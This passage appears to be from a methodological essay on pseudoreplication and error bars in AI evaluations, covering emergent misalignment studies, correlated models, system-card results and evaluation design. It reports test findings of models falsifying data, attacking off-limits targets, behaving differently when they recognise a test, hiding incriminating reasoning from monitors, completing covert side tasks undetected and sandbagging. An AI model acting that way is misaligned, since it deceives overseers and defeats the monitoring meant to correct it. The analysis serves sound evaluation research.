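The distinction matters for research on emergent misalignment, which Nadaf studied, where narrow fine-tuning leads to misbehaviour beyond the task it covered. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a test question before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well it would behave on that question afterwards. If the base model shapes the outcome this much, fine-tuned versions of it will tend to misbehave on the same questions.

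Zhang and colleagues also varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning. They found no successful run that behaved better in general while fitting its training data equally well. That suggests the result doesn't depend on one particular schedule, though a new schedule changes the method, not the training seed.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three models, each fine-tuned on narrow data about medicine, finance or sports. Each model answered 168 unrelated prompts eight times, and the share of misaligned answers was 26.8% for medicine, 34.5% for finance and 27.3% for sports. With 1,344 answers per model, the gap between finance and medicine is more than four naive standard errors. But if repeated fine-tunings on the same data varied with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, the gap would no longer be significant evidence of a difference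 between the two kinds of data. The result that all three models became misaligned is much safer, because it doesn't depend on small differences.

The training data are a facet too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the fine-tuning data. At first, a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately. After the researchers evened out a surface difference in the data without changing its meaning, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Ten training seeds with one dataset would therefore be ten replicates for a claim about that dataset, but only one for a claim about bad advice in general.

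One model per condition can sometimes be informative. In one experiment, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) trained four small models that differed only in how much of their pretraining data was of a certain kind, from 32.5% to 100%, then fine-tuned each to misbehave, once on an easy task and once on a hard one. After the easy task, misbehaviour spread to other areas at about the same rate in all four models (15% to 18%). After the hard task, it spread more widely in models with a larger share of that data.

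This design allows a valid but weak test, like the fertiliser experiment that Hurlbert came to accept. With four models, the correlation between dose and outcome has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level. The eight fine-tunings don't raise the sample size above four, because the dose was applied to the pretrained models.

### Related models and related species

A paper that finds the same behaviour in all twelve models it tests may conclude that language models behave this way. The twelve are unlikely to be independent, because developers train on much of the same public text and use similar architectures. Some models also start from another model's weights, and others are trained on another model's answers (distillation).

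Biologists have the same problem when they compare species. Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, imagines a study of whether brain size increases with body size across eight species. If all eight split from a common ancestor at the same moment and then evolved separately, they are eight independent points. If they are instead four pairs of close relatives, the two species in each pair have inherited nearly the same brain and body sizes, so the study has little more than four independent points.

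In his worst case, 40 species form two groups of 20 close relatives. Within each group, brain and body size are unrelated, but one group happens to be larger in both. A standard test on the 40 species finds a significant relationship, although the number of independent data points is closer to three than to 40. Choosing species at random doesn't help, because they still come from only two groups of close relatives.

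His solution, independent contrasts, uses differences between relatives. Two sister species inherited the same starting point, so the difference between them depends only on what happened after they split. Suppose that evolution is a random walk, and that v_i and v_j are the lengths of the two species' branches on the family tree. The method then repeats four steps:

1. Take two neighbouring species and subtract one's value from the other's.
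2. Divide the difference by √(v_i + v_j), because species that split long ago have had more time to diverge.
3. Replace the pair with an estimate of their ancestor, which is their average weighted by 1/v_i and 1/v_j.
4. Lengthen the ancestor's branch by v_i v_j/(v_i + v_j), because the average is only an estimate.

This gives n − 1 independent differences for each trait from n species. The researcher can then test whether differences in brain size correlate with differences in body size.

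Twelve models, three from each of four developers, would give eleven contrasts, eight within developers and three between them. So related models can be quite informative about how two traits, such as size and honesty, change together, but much less so about how common a trait is. If each developer's three models behave alike because they share a base, the twelve models provide only four outcomes.

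Applying the full method to language models would be difficult. Felsenstein warns that biologists rarely know the family tree in enough detail, and many developers don't publish their models' ancestry. Distillation and shared training text connect separate lineages, so the history isn't a tree. The method also divides small differences between close relatives by a small number, which magnifies the evaluation's noise.

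Felsenstein's fallback needs much less information. A biologist can compare two seals, two whales, two bats and two deer, and count the pairs in which the larger animal has the larger brain. An evaluator could likewise compare a small and a large model from each developer. With four developers, all four comparisons would point in the same direction by chance one time in eight. With six developers, six results in the same direction would be significant at the 5% level, provided the developers' models are independent of each other.

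Felsenstein also allows an exception for traits that respond almost immediately to the current environment, because inheritance then hardly matters. Some model behaviours may be like this. If a developer's latest fine-tuning completely determines whether a model refuses a request, sharing a base model won't make two models agree. Felsenstein asks researchers who rely on this exception to state the assumption openly.

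### Are twelve models from four developers four units?

Shared errors are one way to measure how related models are. In the larger of their two sets of models, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often, and that a shared base architecture added another 7.6 points. In the smaller set, the average pair's agreement was 27 points above chance, but a shared developer added only 2.2 points, so most of the similarity was also present between models from different developers.

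Models from different companies can also be related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them. An evaluator who counted developers would have counted these two models as independent.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. Pairwise correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architectures as possible causes. But these correlations overstate how similar the models are. The error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, so a surprising outcome pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction, even if the forecasters have nothing in common.

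Suppose the correlation in some behaviour is ρ_w between two models from the same developer and ρ_b between two from different developers. With three models from each of four developers, the effective number of models is

12 / (1 + 2ρ_w + 9ρ_b)

| Same developer (ρ_w) | Different developers (ρ_b) | Effective number of models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.2 |

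These correlations are assumptions, and error correlations on multiple-choice questions aren't automatically a valid substitute for them. Two models may make the same mistakes in chemistry but differ completely in honesty.

Whether ρ_b matters depends on the claim. If the claim is about current language models, what they all have in common is part of the answer, so the rows with ρ_b = 0 apply. If the claim extends to future models with different data or architectures, the shared ancestry of current models adds uncertainty that testing more of them cannot remove.

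Lin recommends treating the model as the experimental unit when a study compares several models. With fewer than about five independent models, results should describe only the models tested, and multilevel analysis needs roughly 20 or more models for stable variance estimates. By that standard, most comparisons of frontier models describe particular products, which may be what a buyer or regulator needs.

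### Why 500 personas are not 500 participants

Some researchers ask a language model to play many people, such as a retired teacher in Ohio or a young nurse in Leeds, and analyse the answers as survey responses. Milička distinguishes the model, which he calls a substrate, from the entities it simulates, so 500 personas played by one model are 500 entities that share one substrate.

The personas can be replicates for a claim about how this model portrays people, because each persona is an item and a fresh test would use new ones. For a claim about real people, the sample also contains only one model, and that model's errors about people affect every persona.

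Suppose 60% of the 500 personas support a policy. The usual formula gives a margin of 4.3 points. If different models' estimates typically miss the real figure by 8 points (again an assumption), the realistic margin is 16.3 points. Using 5,000 personas would reduce the usual margin to 1.4 points but the realistic one only to 15.7.

Real crowds often do better than this because people make different mistakes. When people guess a quantity, some guess too high and others too low, so the average can be very accurate. In a 2023 study that Lin reviews, simulated participants reproduced some well-known experiments on human behaviour but not this wisdom of crowds. Lin attributes this to the participants acting as one body of knowledge, without the independent errors that make averaging work.

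Simulated people also tend to be too similar to one another. Lin describes work in which ChatGPT matched average political attitudes but showed less variation than real respondents and reversed some relationships between attitudes and other characteristics. Less variation makes error bars even narrower. It also leads researchers to underestimate how many participants they need when they use simulated data to plan a real survey. If the simulated standard deviation is half the real one, the standard formula gives a quarter of the required sample size.

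Using several models would reveal some of the differences between them, but not the mistakes they share. To support a claim about people, researchers have to compare the simulation with data from people in the relevant population.

### When nobody can afford a second training run

The obvious objection is that repeating a frontier training run for an error bar costs far too much. Even small models are expensive to train many times. Each of the 25 BERT models took about four and a half days to train on 16 specialised chips. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because they preferred more seeds to larger models. They mention one set of ten models with 7 billion parameters, but it remains unpublished.

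The objection is right about pretraining, but many safety claims concern fine-tuning, which is much cheaper. Unlike ecologists, who can't copy a lake, a laboratory can start every run from the same base model. It can fine-tune ten copies with the new method and ten with the old one, using different training seeds. The result applies to that base model, which may be the only one the laboratory plans to release.

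Smaller models can provide a rough value for σ_s, but this is risky. In the Pythia runs, the models' internal representations changed in very similar ways during training across sizes, but both failed runs were at the largest size, and none of the 40 smaller runs failed in that way. Stopping the runs early would save little compute, because van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably.

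When replication is impossible, a laboratory can rely on the size of the change instead of a significance test, as in the whole-lake experiments that Hurlbert praised. If a new method reduces cheating from 60% of runs to 1%, and smaller or earlier models suggest that retraining shifts the rate by about 5 points, chance variation between training runs is not a plausible explanation. By the same reasoning, a drop from 30% to 20% would be only weak evidence that the method works.

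Ecologists who fertilise a lake know what they changed, but successive frontier models usually differ in size, data and several training methods at once. Even a huge improvement may therefore not be due to the method the developer wants to credit. A fair comparison needs a second model that differs only in that method, which brings back the problem of cost.

None of this weakens a claim about the model itself, which may be the one that people will use. But that claim stops applying when the developer changes the model. Lin cites large performance differences between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, so evaluators have to name the exact version they tested.

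## How do published evaluation reports overstate certainty?

Most published benchmarks give no measure of uncertainty. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The figure is a little rough because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately on how to classify it.

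The 16% figure counts any kind of uncertainty estimate, so the share of benchmarks that support claims about new questions is probably lower. For example, Bean and colleagues credit GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, for reporting standard deviations over multiple runs, but those leave out the variation between questions.

Of the ten benchmarks Messing surveyed, only two, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, had intervals that cover the sampling of items, and none separated out the variance due to wording or temperature. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), researchers also often compare model graders' scores without allowing for the graders' own errors. Some first report how well the grader agrees with people and then analyse its raw scores as if they were correct. This isn't safe even when agreement is high, because for some common measures of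 agreement, higher agreement went with a higher risk of false positives.

The conference review doesn't cover system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's testing when they release it. In a preliminary check of nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both harmful cases and trials. No disclosure described how the trials depended on each other. Without this information, a reader can't calculate an effective sample size.

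Reporting practice varies between developers and from one result to the next. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and o3, all of which included the same virology test. Only Google's report gave labelled confidence intervals for that test, but it left out the human scores that the other two provided. None of the three stated concretely what result would have disproved its conclusion about the model's capabilities.

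Outsiders often can't fill the gaps by repeating the tests. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that several of the strongest results depend on internal testing software, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. It found similar practices at OpenAI and Google.

### Error bars that leave out the tasks

A report can also overstate certainty when its error bars leave out some of the uncertainty the reader cares about. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, which has fewer than 100 tasks, for basing its confidence intervals only on differences between repeated runs. Intervals computed this way omit the variance between tasks, because every run uses the same set.

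The effect can be large. Suppose a benchmark has 90 tasks whose difficulty is evenly spread, as in Miller's example.

| Runs per task | 5 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% margin from reruns only | ±3.8 points | ±1.9 points | ±0.8 points |
| 95% margin for similar tasks | ±7.1 points | ±6.3 points | ±6.0 points |

A tester who publishes the first row can make the error bar as small as the budget allows.

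The rerun interval is right for claims about those 90 tasks, but not for broader claims such as "this agent can do 60% of command-line work". Wang accepts it for comparing two models when run-to-run noise dominates.

The way developers draw error bars can shrink them further. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* criticises AI laboratories that plot one standard error on each side of a score, which makes the uncertainty look about half as large as a 95% interval would. If the standard error is also naive, the two errors multiply. In the invented evaluation of 40 scenarios, one naive standard error is 1.45 points, about a sixth of the correct 95% margin for similar scenarios, which is 8.5 points if the intraclass correlation is one third.

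### What the counts mean in one system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains very broad and very narrow tests of how the model behaves. Many of them compare Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Two outside groups, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, contributed their own tests.

| Test | Result for Astra | What limits a wider claim |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo: falsifying data in a research task | 17 of 10,000 runs | 1 task |
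| UK institute: attacking targets outside a simulated assignment | 60 of 499 samples, or 2 of 500 with stricter instructions | 1 kind of situation |
| OpenAI: attacking planted computer services | No attacks | 2 services |
| OpenAI: serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work | Flags on 34 of 54,218 tasks | 1 monitor |

Apollo's count gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.10% to 0.27% for how often Astra falsifies data in that task. This is unusually precise, and Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs, so the two models clearly differ on this task. But the 10,000 runs are still one replicate for a claim about research tasks in general. Apollo also ran the task 20,000 times with prompts that explained the harm inaccurate data would do, and saw no false labels. The rate therefore depends on the prompt, and the narrow interval can't reflect that variation.

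Apollo did not treat its low rates as strong evidence. It tested six environments in three days. Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one effort setting and in 50.6% at the highest. If Astra behaves better when it recognises a test, every run of a recognisable test shares that bias, and adding runs can't remove it.

The UK institute placed Astra in simulations of difficult cybersecurity tests and counted how often it went after targets that weren't part of the assignment. Treating the samples as independent, 60 of 499 gives an interval of 9.5% to 15.2%. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500, an interval of about 0.05% to 1.4%. Both intervals can be accurate for their own version of the test, yet neither contains the other version's result. A developer that published only one version could give either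 a reassuring or an alarming figure, each with a tight error bar. (The stricter instruction isn't a paraphrase, because it changes what the model has permission to do.)

In OpenAI's own test, each problem included a planted service that the model was not permitted to attack. At maximum effort, Sol mounted substantial attacks in 55.4% of cases and Astra in none. This is good evidence that the models differ on these services. But the test used only two such services, which is too few to establish how Astra treats off-limits systems in general. Even if the two were a random sample, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of such services that Astra would attack is 78%, since 0.22² is about 0.05.

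OpenAI's card warns that the result covers two planted services during unusually difficult problems and "provides limited evidence about other tasks". Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of why an absence of failures doesn't establish reliability elsewhere. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, is the summary that most people read, and it overstates the result. It presents the result as evidence that users can delegate tasks with greater confidence, and the passage gives the rates as 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra without mentioning that there were only two services.

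In the card's test of jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, the attacker model that wrote each prompt is another unit to account for. Half the prompts came from an attacker that had not supplied any training data. OpenAI reports 95% confidence intervals for the refusal rates and uses this new attacker to test whether Astra's robustness generalises. The design is sensible, but all the prompts from the new attacker form one cluster for a claim about unfamiliar attackers.

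### A broad comparison with one monitor

In the simulation of coding work, the number of independent replicates is much closer to the reported count. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of its coding tool, gave each task to each model once, and had an automated monitor flag misbehaviour. The sample size therefore came from different tasks instead of repeated runs. Astra received 34 flags for serious cases and Sol received 73.

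If the tasks are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 30% to 69%. Some tasks probably came from the same employee or project, so that interval may be too narrow. But the difference would remain significant unless the design effect exceeded about 3.5. Clustering that strong seems unlikely because the flags are rare and spread over many tasks, though a few unusual projects could produce it.

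The larger uncertainty comes from the monitor, which judged the models' written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in that reasoning. If the monitor detects a smaller share of Astra's misbehaviour, some of the apparent improvement comes from missed cases rather than better behaviour. To explain the whole difference, the monitor would have to be about half as likely to detect a serious case by Astra as one by Sol. That may not be true, but running more tasks can't rule it out.

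OpenAI describes the result as a signal about its internal use of the model and warns that outside use may differ. The claim of "roughly half" as many flags fits the estimate and the design.

The choice of test items can also favour the newer model. Some of the card's tests use conversations that earlier OpenAI models handled badly, and some use prompts designed to jailbreak those models. OpenAI discloses this and says that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

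Suppose an old model's chances of behaving well are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across conversations, and a tester keeps only the conversations in which it failed once. If the tester runs the old model on them again, it will behave well 33% of the time, because some of the original failures were bad luck. A new model that is no better overall but tends to fail in different conversations will behave well 50% of the time. The 17-point gap comes entirely from the selection, and the usual error bar on each score does not account for it.

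### What can a test with no failures show?

Safety reports often list zero failures. Suppose a laboratory runs a model 50 times on each of 20 scenarios and sees no failures in 1,000 runs. If the runs are independent and the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 0.3%, so the laboratory might report with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%. The rule of three approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of trials.

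For similar scenarios, that bound holds only if the intraclass correlation is zero. If the correlation is 1, the 1,000 runs provide 20 independent results, and the bound becomes

1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%

Even if almost one in seven similar scenarios made the model fail every time, the laboratory would still have had a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

For cases in between, Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each scenario has its own failure rate and those rates follow a flexible curve called a beta distribution. Applied to the 20 scenarios, it gives these upper bounds on the average failure rate:

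| Intraclass correlation | 0 | 0.1 | 1/3 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% upper bound | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.1% | 9.8% | 13.9% |

A test with no failures can't show which column applies, because every score is the same and there is no variation from which to estimate the correlation. The laboratory has to estimate it from other models or related tests that did produce failures. A laboratory that reports only the 0.3% has chosen the most favourable column without saying so.

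Kaur also argues against dismissing clean results, because their value depends on how common the failure would be in an unsafe model. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, the simple upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%. The table shows how often a model with a given harm rate would produce a clean result by chance, assuming independent prompts.

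| True harm rate | Chance of no harmful answers in 520 prompts | Prompts needed to reduce that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 |

An AdvBench result with no harmful responses is strong evidence against a harm rate of 1% but almost none against a rate of 0.01%. Clustered prompts would weaken the evidence in every row of the table.

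Kaur expresses the same point as a change in the odds between two hypotheses, one in which the harm rate is p and one in which it is half of that. A clean result in n independent trials multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))ⁿ

Suppose a model gives harmful answers either at a rate p or at half that rate. If p is 1%, a test of 520 prompts with no harmful answers divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14. If p is 0.1%, the same result divides them by only 1.3, while a single harmful answer would multiply them by 1.5. When p is below about 0.13%, one harmful answer is therefore more informative than a clean test of this size. When p is around 1%, a single harmful answer in 520 prompts favours the lower rate, because about five would be expected at the higher one.

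When a human expert tries 100 prompts, choosing each after seeing the last answer, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. Counting it as 100 would be pseudoreplication. A single campaign can still be strong evidence. If a skilled team would find harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a campaign that finds none divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. With a fixed set of prompts, the same reduction would take about 4,400 prompts, all answered harmlessly, if unsafe models gave harmful answers 0.1% of the time and safe ones 0.05%. The team's true success rates are hard to find out, because that requires trying the team on models already known to be safe or unsafe.

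Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 mixes two units, prompts and responses. As Kaur describes it, Anthropic tested 328 prompts and found a harmful response to four of them, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce a harmful response. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and didn't report how many of those were harmful.

If each of the four cases included between one and five harmful responses, then between 0.24% and 1.22% of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Dividing four by 1,640 gives the lowest of these values, with an interval of 0.07% to 0.62% that excludes most of the possible range. Anthropic reported that one of the four prompts succeeded in about half of its samples, so at least one cluster was partly consistent. The missing count of harmful responses matters for a claim about deployment because responses are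 what users receive.

A count of zero failures can also come from a grader or monitor that misses cases. If a monitor catches only a share s of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate from n independent trials becomes about 3/(ns), so a monitor that catches one failure in ten makes the bound ten times larger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that internal monitoring "did not find any instances of sandbagging", meaning deliberate underperformance. This accurately describes what the monitoring found, but it doesn't establish that no sandbagging occurred. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

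In the same card, Anthropic showed restraint in interpreting a test of political influence campaigns. A version of the model without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a higher level of risk, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive, partly because the test used simulated people as targets.

Some dangerous-capability tests are too small even without accounting for clustering. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the absence of a capability as a hypothesis to test against a stated threshold. They find that several widely cited negative results had too few trials for the thresholds implied by the policy claims based on them. Their calculation assumes independent trials, so the shortfall would be larger if the tasks were related.

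Evaluators who report a precise bound also need to argue for what level of risk is acceptable. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually fail to explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate that a model is safe. The companies would still need to explain this even if they reported correct confidence intervals.

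### Error bars that are too wide

Some reports overstate their uncertainty, especially when they compare models. Wang cites a table in Meta's Llama 3 report that gives each model a separate 95% margin of around 7 points. Judged by those margins, one model would have to lead another by about 10 points for the difference to be statistically significant. With a paired comparison on the same questions, a much smaller lead could be significant.

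Checking whether two error bars overlap is also a poor substitute for a significance test. For two independent scores with equal standard errors, 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006, well below the usual threshold. Bars of one standard error mislead in the opposite direction, since they just touch at a p-value of about 0.16.

Wide intervals can make a safety claim too confident when the claim is that nothing got worse. Suppose an old model fails on 10 of 500 prompts and its successor fails on 20. An unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.06, so the developer could report no significant change. But if the new model fails on the same 10 prompts and 10 others, every change is for the worse, and a paired test gives a p-value of 0.002.

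OpenAI reports that Astra scored lower than Sol on hateful content in image tests, but that the difference isn't statistically significant. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1's net accuracy on factual questions as slightly below Mythos 5's, but within error bars. Either difference may well be noise, but a non-significant result supports that reading only if the test could have detected a decline large enough to matter.

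## Which designs and analyses fix the problem?

Design has to come first, because no analysis can add independent units that nobody sampled. *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication* (Lazic, Mellor and colleagues, 2020) shows this with an experiment on six pregnant rodents. Some received valproic acid and the others saline, and the researchers measured how much 24 of the offspring moved. Lazic and colleagues then enlarged the dataset with slightly altered copies of the measurements. Doubling the number of litters made the estimated effect of valproic acid more precise, but doubling the number of animals per litter did not. For a second drug, which the researchers had assigned to individual offspring within each litter, both enlargements improved precision.

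### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a laboratory can afford 1,000 calls to a model that behaves honestly about 70% of the time. The variance is 0.04 between scenarios, 0.02 between wordings within a scenario and 0.15 between runs. For a claim about similar scenarios, the formula for nested wordings gives these standard errors:

| Scenarios | Wordings per scenario | Runs per wording | Standard error (points) |
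|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 24.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 10 | 4.8 |
| 40 | 1 | 25 | 4.1 |
| 200 | 5 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

A tester who treated the answers as independent would report an error of at most 1.6 points for any of these designs. The number of scenarios affects the error most. Forty scenarios with one wording each give a slightly smaller error than 20 scenarios with five wordings each.

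The last row is the most precise, but it leaves the run-to-run variance unknown. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) used three runs for this reason.

The table also assumes that new scenarios cost nothing. Let c_s be the cost of writing and checking a scenario, c_r the cost of a run, and σ_in² the variance within a scenario. A budget B pays for B/(c_s + Kc_r) scenarios with K runs each, so the variance of the average is

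(σ_b² + σ_in²/K)(c_s + Kc_r) / B

This is smallest when

K = √( (c_s/c_r) × (σ_in²/σ_b²) )

Suppose a scenario costs $50, a run costs $1, and every run uses a fresh wording at no extra cost. Then σ_in² is 0.17, and the rule gives about 15 runs per scenario. With $6,500, the laboratory could buy 100 scenarios with 15 runs each and get a standard error of 2.3 points. For the same money, the standard error would be 4.1 points with one run per scenario, 2.5 with five, and 2.6 with 50. The laboratory therefore needs only a rough idea of the costs and variances.

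The best number of runs per problem is much lower when a model tends to pass or fail the same problems every time. For the LeetCode problems that Zhou and colleagues tested, the rule becomes K = 0.53√(c_s/c_r), where K is the number of runs per problem, c_s is the cost of a new problem and c_r is the cost of a run. A second run becomes worthwhile only when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, and five runs are best when it costs about 88 times as much.

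The advice changes for a claim about a fixed benchmark. When a tester randomly samples M of a benchmark's N₀ items, *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) gives the between-item part of the variance as (1 − M/N₀)S²/M, where S² is the variance between items. This part disappears when the tester covers every item. If running a new item takes no more resources than a repeat, the tester should therefore cover the whole benchmark before repeating anything.

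*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) presents a method for dividing a fixed number of outputs between covering more tasks and repeating them. The method uses disagreement between runs of the same task to decide how narrow the interval can be. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it used 1,100 outputs for each of 16 model configurations. Its intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of the 16, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

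### Generalisability theory

These calculations need variances, which a laboratory rarely knows in advance. In generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, a pilot called a G-study estimates the variance from each facet. A projection called a D-study then uses those estimates to predict the precision of designs that nobody has run yet.

Suppose the laboratory pilots 30 scenarios with three wordings each and two runs per wording, 180 calls in total. It can work outwards from the runs:

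1. The scatter between runs of the same wording gives the run-to-run variance, 0.15.
2. The averages for each wording vary within a scenario by 0.095. Half of the run-to-run variance, 0.075, is still in those averages, so the variance between wordings is 0.02.
3. The scenario averages vary by 0.072. A third of 0.095 comes from wordings and runs, which leaves 0.04 between scenarios.

To project the variance, the laboratory puts these numbers into the variance formula for each design it can afford. A small pilot makes the projection imprecise. With 30 scenarios, the estimate of 0.04 has a standard error of roughly 0.02. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026), a study of budgets for testing search agents, also cites earlier work showing that projections are sensitive to the pilot sample.

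A projection's ranking of the possible improvements may be more reliable than its exact numbers. In simulations under his default assumptions, Messing found that the ranking always identified the best single improvement.

The pilot must vary every facet that the laboratory wants to learn about. If the aim is to compare models, Stanford AIMS Lab gives the error variance for n_i items and n_r graders as

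σ_pi²/n_i + σ_pr²/n_r + σ_pir²/(n_i n_r)

The first term arises because some models do unusually well on some items, and the second because some graders favour some models. The third covers everything else, including random noise. Adding items shrinks the first and third terms but not the second.

Messing tested this approach on MMLU by comparing three ways to use the same number of calls. The first two used a single prompt, either to ask each question three times or to ask as many questions as possible once each. The third was to use the remaining 170 questions before adding prompts, a plan based on a projection from a 30-question pilot.

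Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as the projected design. Asking each question once worked well until the questions ran out. Its error then stopped falling, and at larger budgets the projected design had about half as much. This gap probably arises because wording, though it accounted for only 2.7% of the variance, makes up much of the error that remains once a tester has asked every question in the pool.

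Messing projected the standard error of 360 designs for the AILuminate safety items, starting from 141 items with one prompt, one grader and one run.

| Design | Cost | Projected standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer items, more graders | Same | 9% lower |
| 3 prompts, 3 graders, 1 run | 9 times | 49% lower |
| 5 prompts, 3 graders, 8 runs | 120 times | Only a further 5% lower |

Nine times as many independent units would have reduced the error by 67%, so even the middle design is less precise than it would be if all its measurements were independent. The most expensive design adds mostly prompts and runs, which contributed little of the variance. These are projections from a pilot with three graders, not measured errors, but the gains shrink so sharply that a better pilot would probably show the same pattern.

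### Interleaving the conditions

A comparison also needs protection from events that affect many runs at once. Suppose a laboratory runs its agent with the old system prompt on Monday and the new one on Tuesday. If the provider silently updates the model overnight and the update raises the agent's honesty score by 6 points, the laboratory will credit the gain to the new prompt.

Such updates seem to be common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses through which customers reach a model, every hour for more than four months and concluded that undisclosed changes are pervasive. It detected likely changes on the endpoints of one provider, Fireworks, at a rate of 2.2 per year. If changes come at random at that rate, a two-week evaluation would have about an 8% chance of including one.

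*GardenBench* (2026), a small benchmark designed for daily use, recorded a slight drop in GPT-5.6 Sol's performance from July 26 to July 27. On July 29, OpenAI announced changes to the deployed model. The drop could have been chance, but a tester who had run one prompt on July 26 and another on July 27 could not have told whether a difference in scores came from the prompts, a change in the model, or chance.

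Interleaving the runs spreads events such as an overnight update over both conditions. For each scenario, the laboratory makes a block that contains one run with each prompt, shuffles the order within the block, and then shuffles the blocks. It sends all requests to the same servers and records the time and model version of each. If an outage interrupts a block, the laboratory repeats the whole block. An overnight update then affects about half the runs in each condition and largely cancels out of the difference between them.

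Using the same hour on different days isn't a safe substitute, because Tschisgale and Wulff found that the daily pattern in GPT-4o's scores appeared to differ between weekdays.

Shuffling the order of runs also justifies the significance test. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018) argue in *Training in experimental design and statistics is essential* that tests in laboratory experiments depend on random assignment, not random sampling. For example, a randomised test on a single mouse is valid for that mouse if earlier treatments have no lasting effect and there is no trend over time. For an AI model, starting each run in a fresh environment deals with lasting effects, and shuffling deals with trends.

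Interleaving protects the difference between the prompts, but not the score for either one. If the model was unusually weak that week, both scores will be low. And if the update changed how the model responds to the new prompt, the measured effect is an average over two versions of the model.

### Six analyses of one dataset

Suppose a laboratory runs its agent ten times on each of eight scenarios. The agent is honest in 10, 10, 10, 9, 7, 6, 3 and 1 of the ten runs, which is 56 of 80, or 70%. For a claim about similar scenarios, six analyses give quite different intervals:

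| Analysis | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Treat all 80 runs as independent | 60% to 80% |
| Average each scenario, then use a t interval | 41% to 99% |
| Clustered standard error with the usual 1.96 | 48% to 92% |
| Cluster bootstrap | About 46% to 91% |
| Mixed-effects model | 41% to 99% |
| Hierarchical Bayesian model | About 48% to 87% |

**Averaging to the unit** is the simplest valid option. The eight scenario averages have a standard deviation of 34.6 points, and dividing by √8 gives a standard error of 12.2. Multiplying by 2.36, the t multiplier for eight units, gives a 95% interval that extends about 29 points either side of the mean. The interval is wide because there are only eight scenarios, and with slightly more extreme data it would run past 100%. Calculating it on a log-odds scale avoids that and gives 37% to 90%.

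Averaging discards the number of runs behind each average, which matters when the numbers are unequal. Lazic and colleagues compared several analyses of 354 neurons from nine mice, some of which had received fatty acids. One control mouse supplied only two neurons. Its data received 1.2% of the weight in the control group when they pooled the neurons, but 20% when they averaged each mouse's neurons first.

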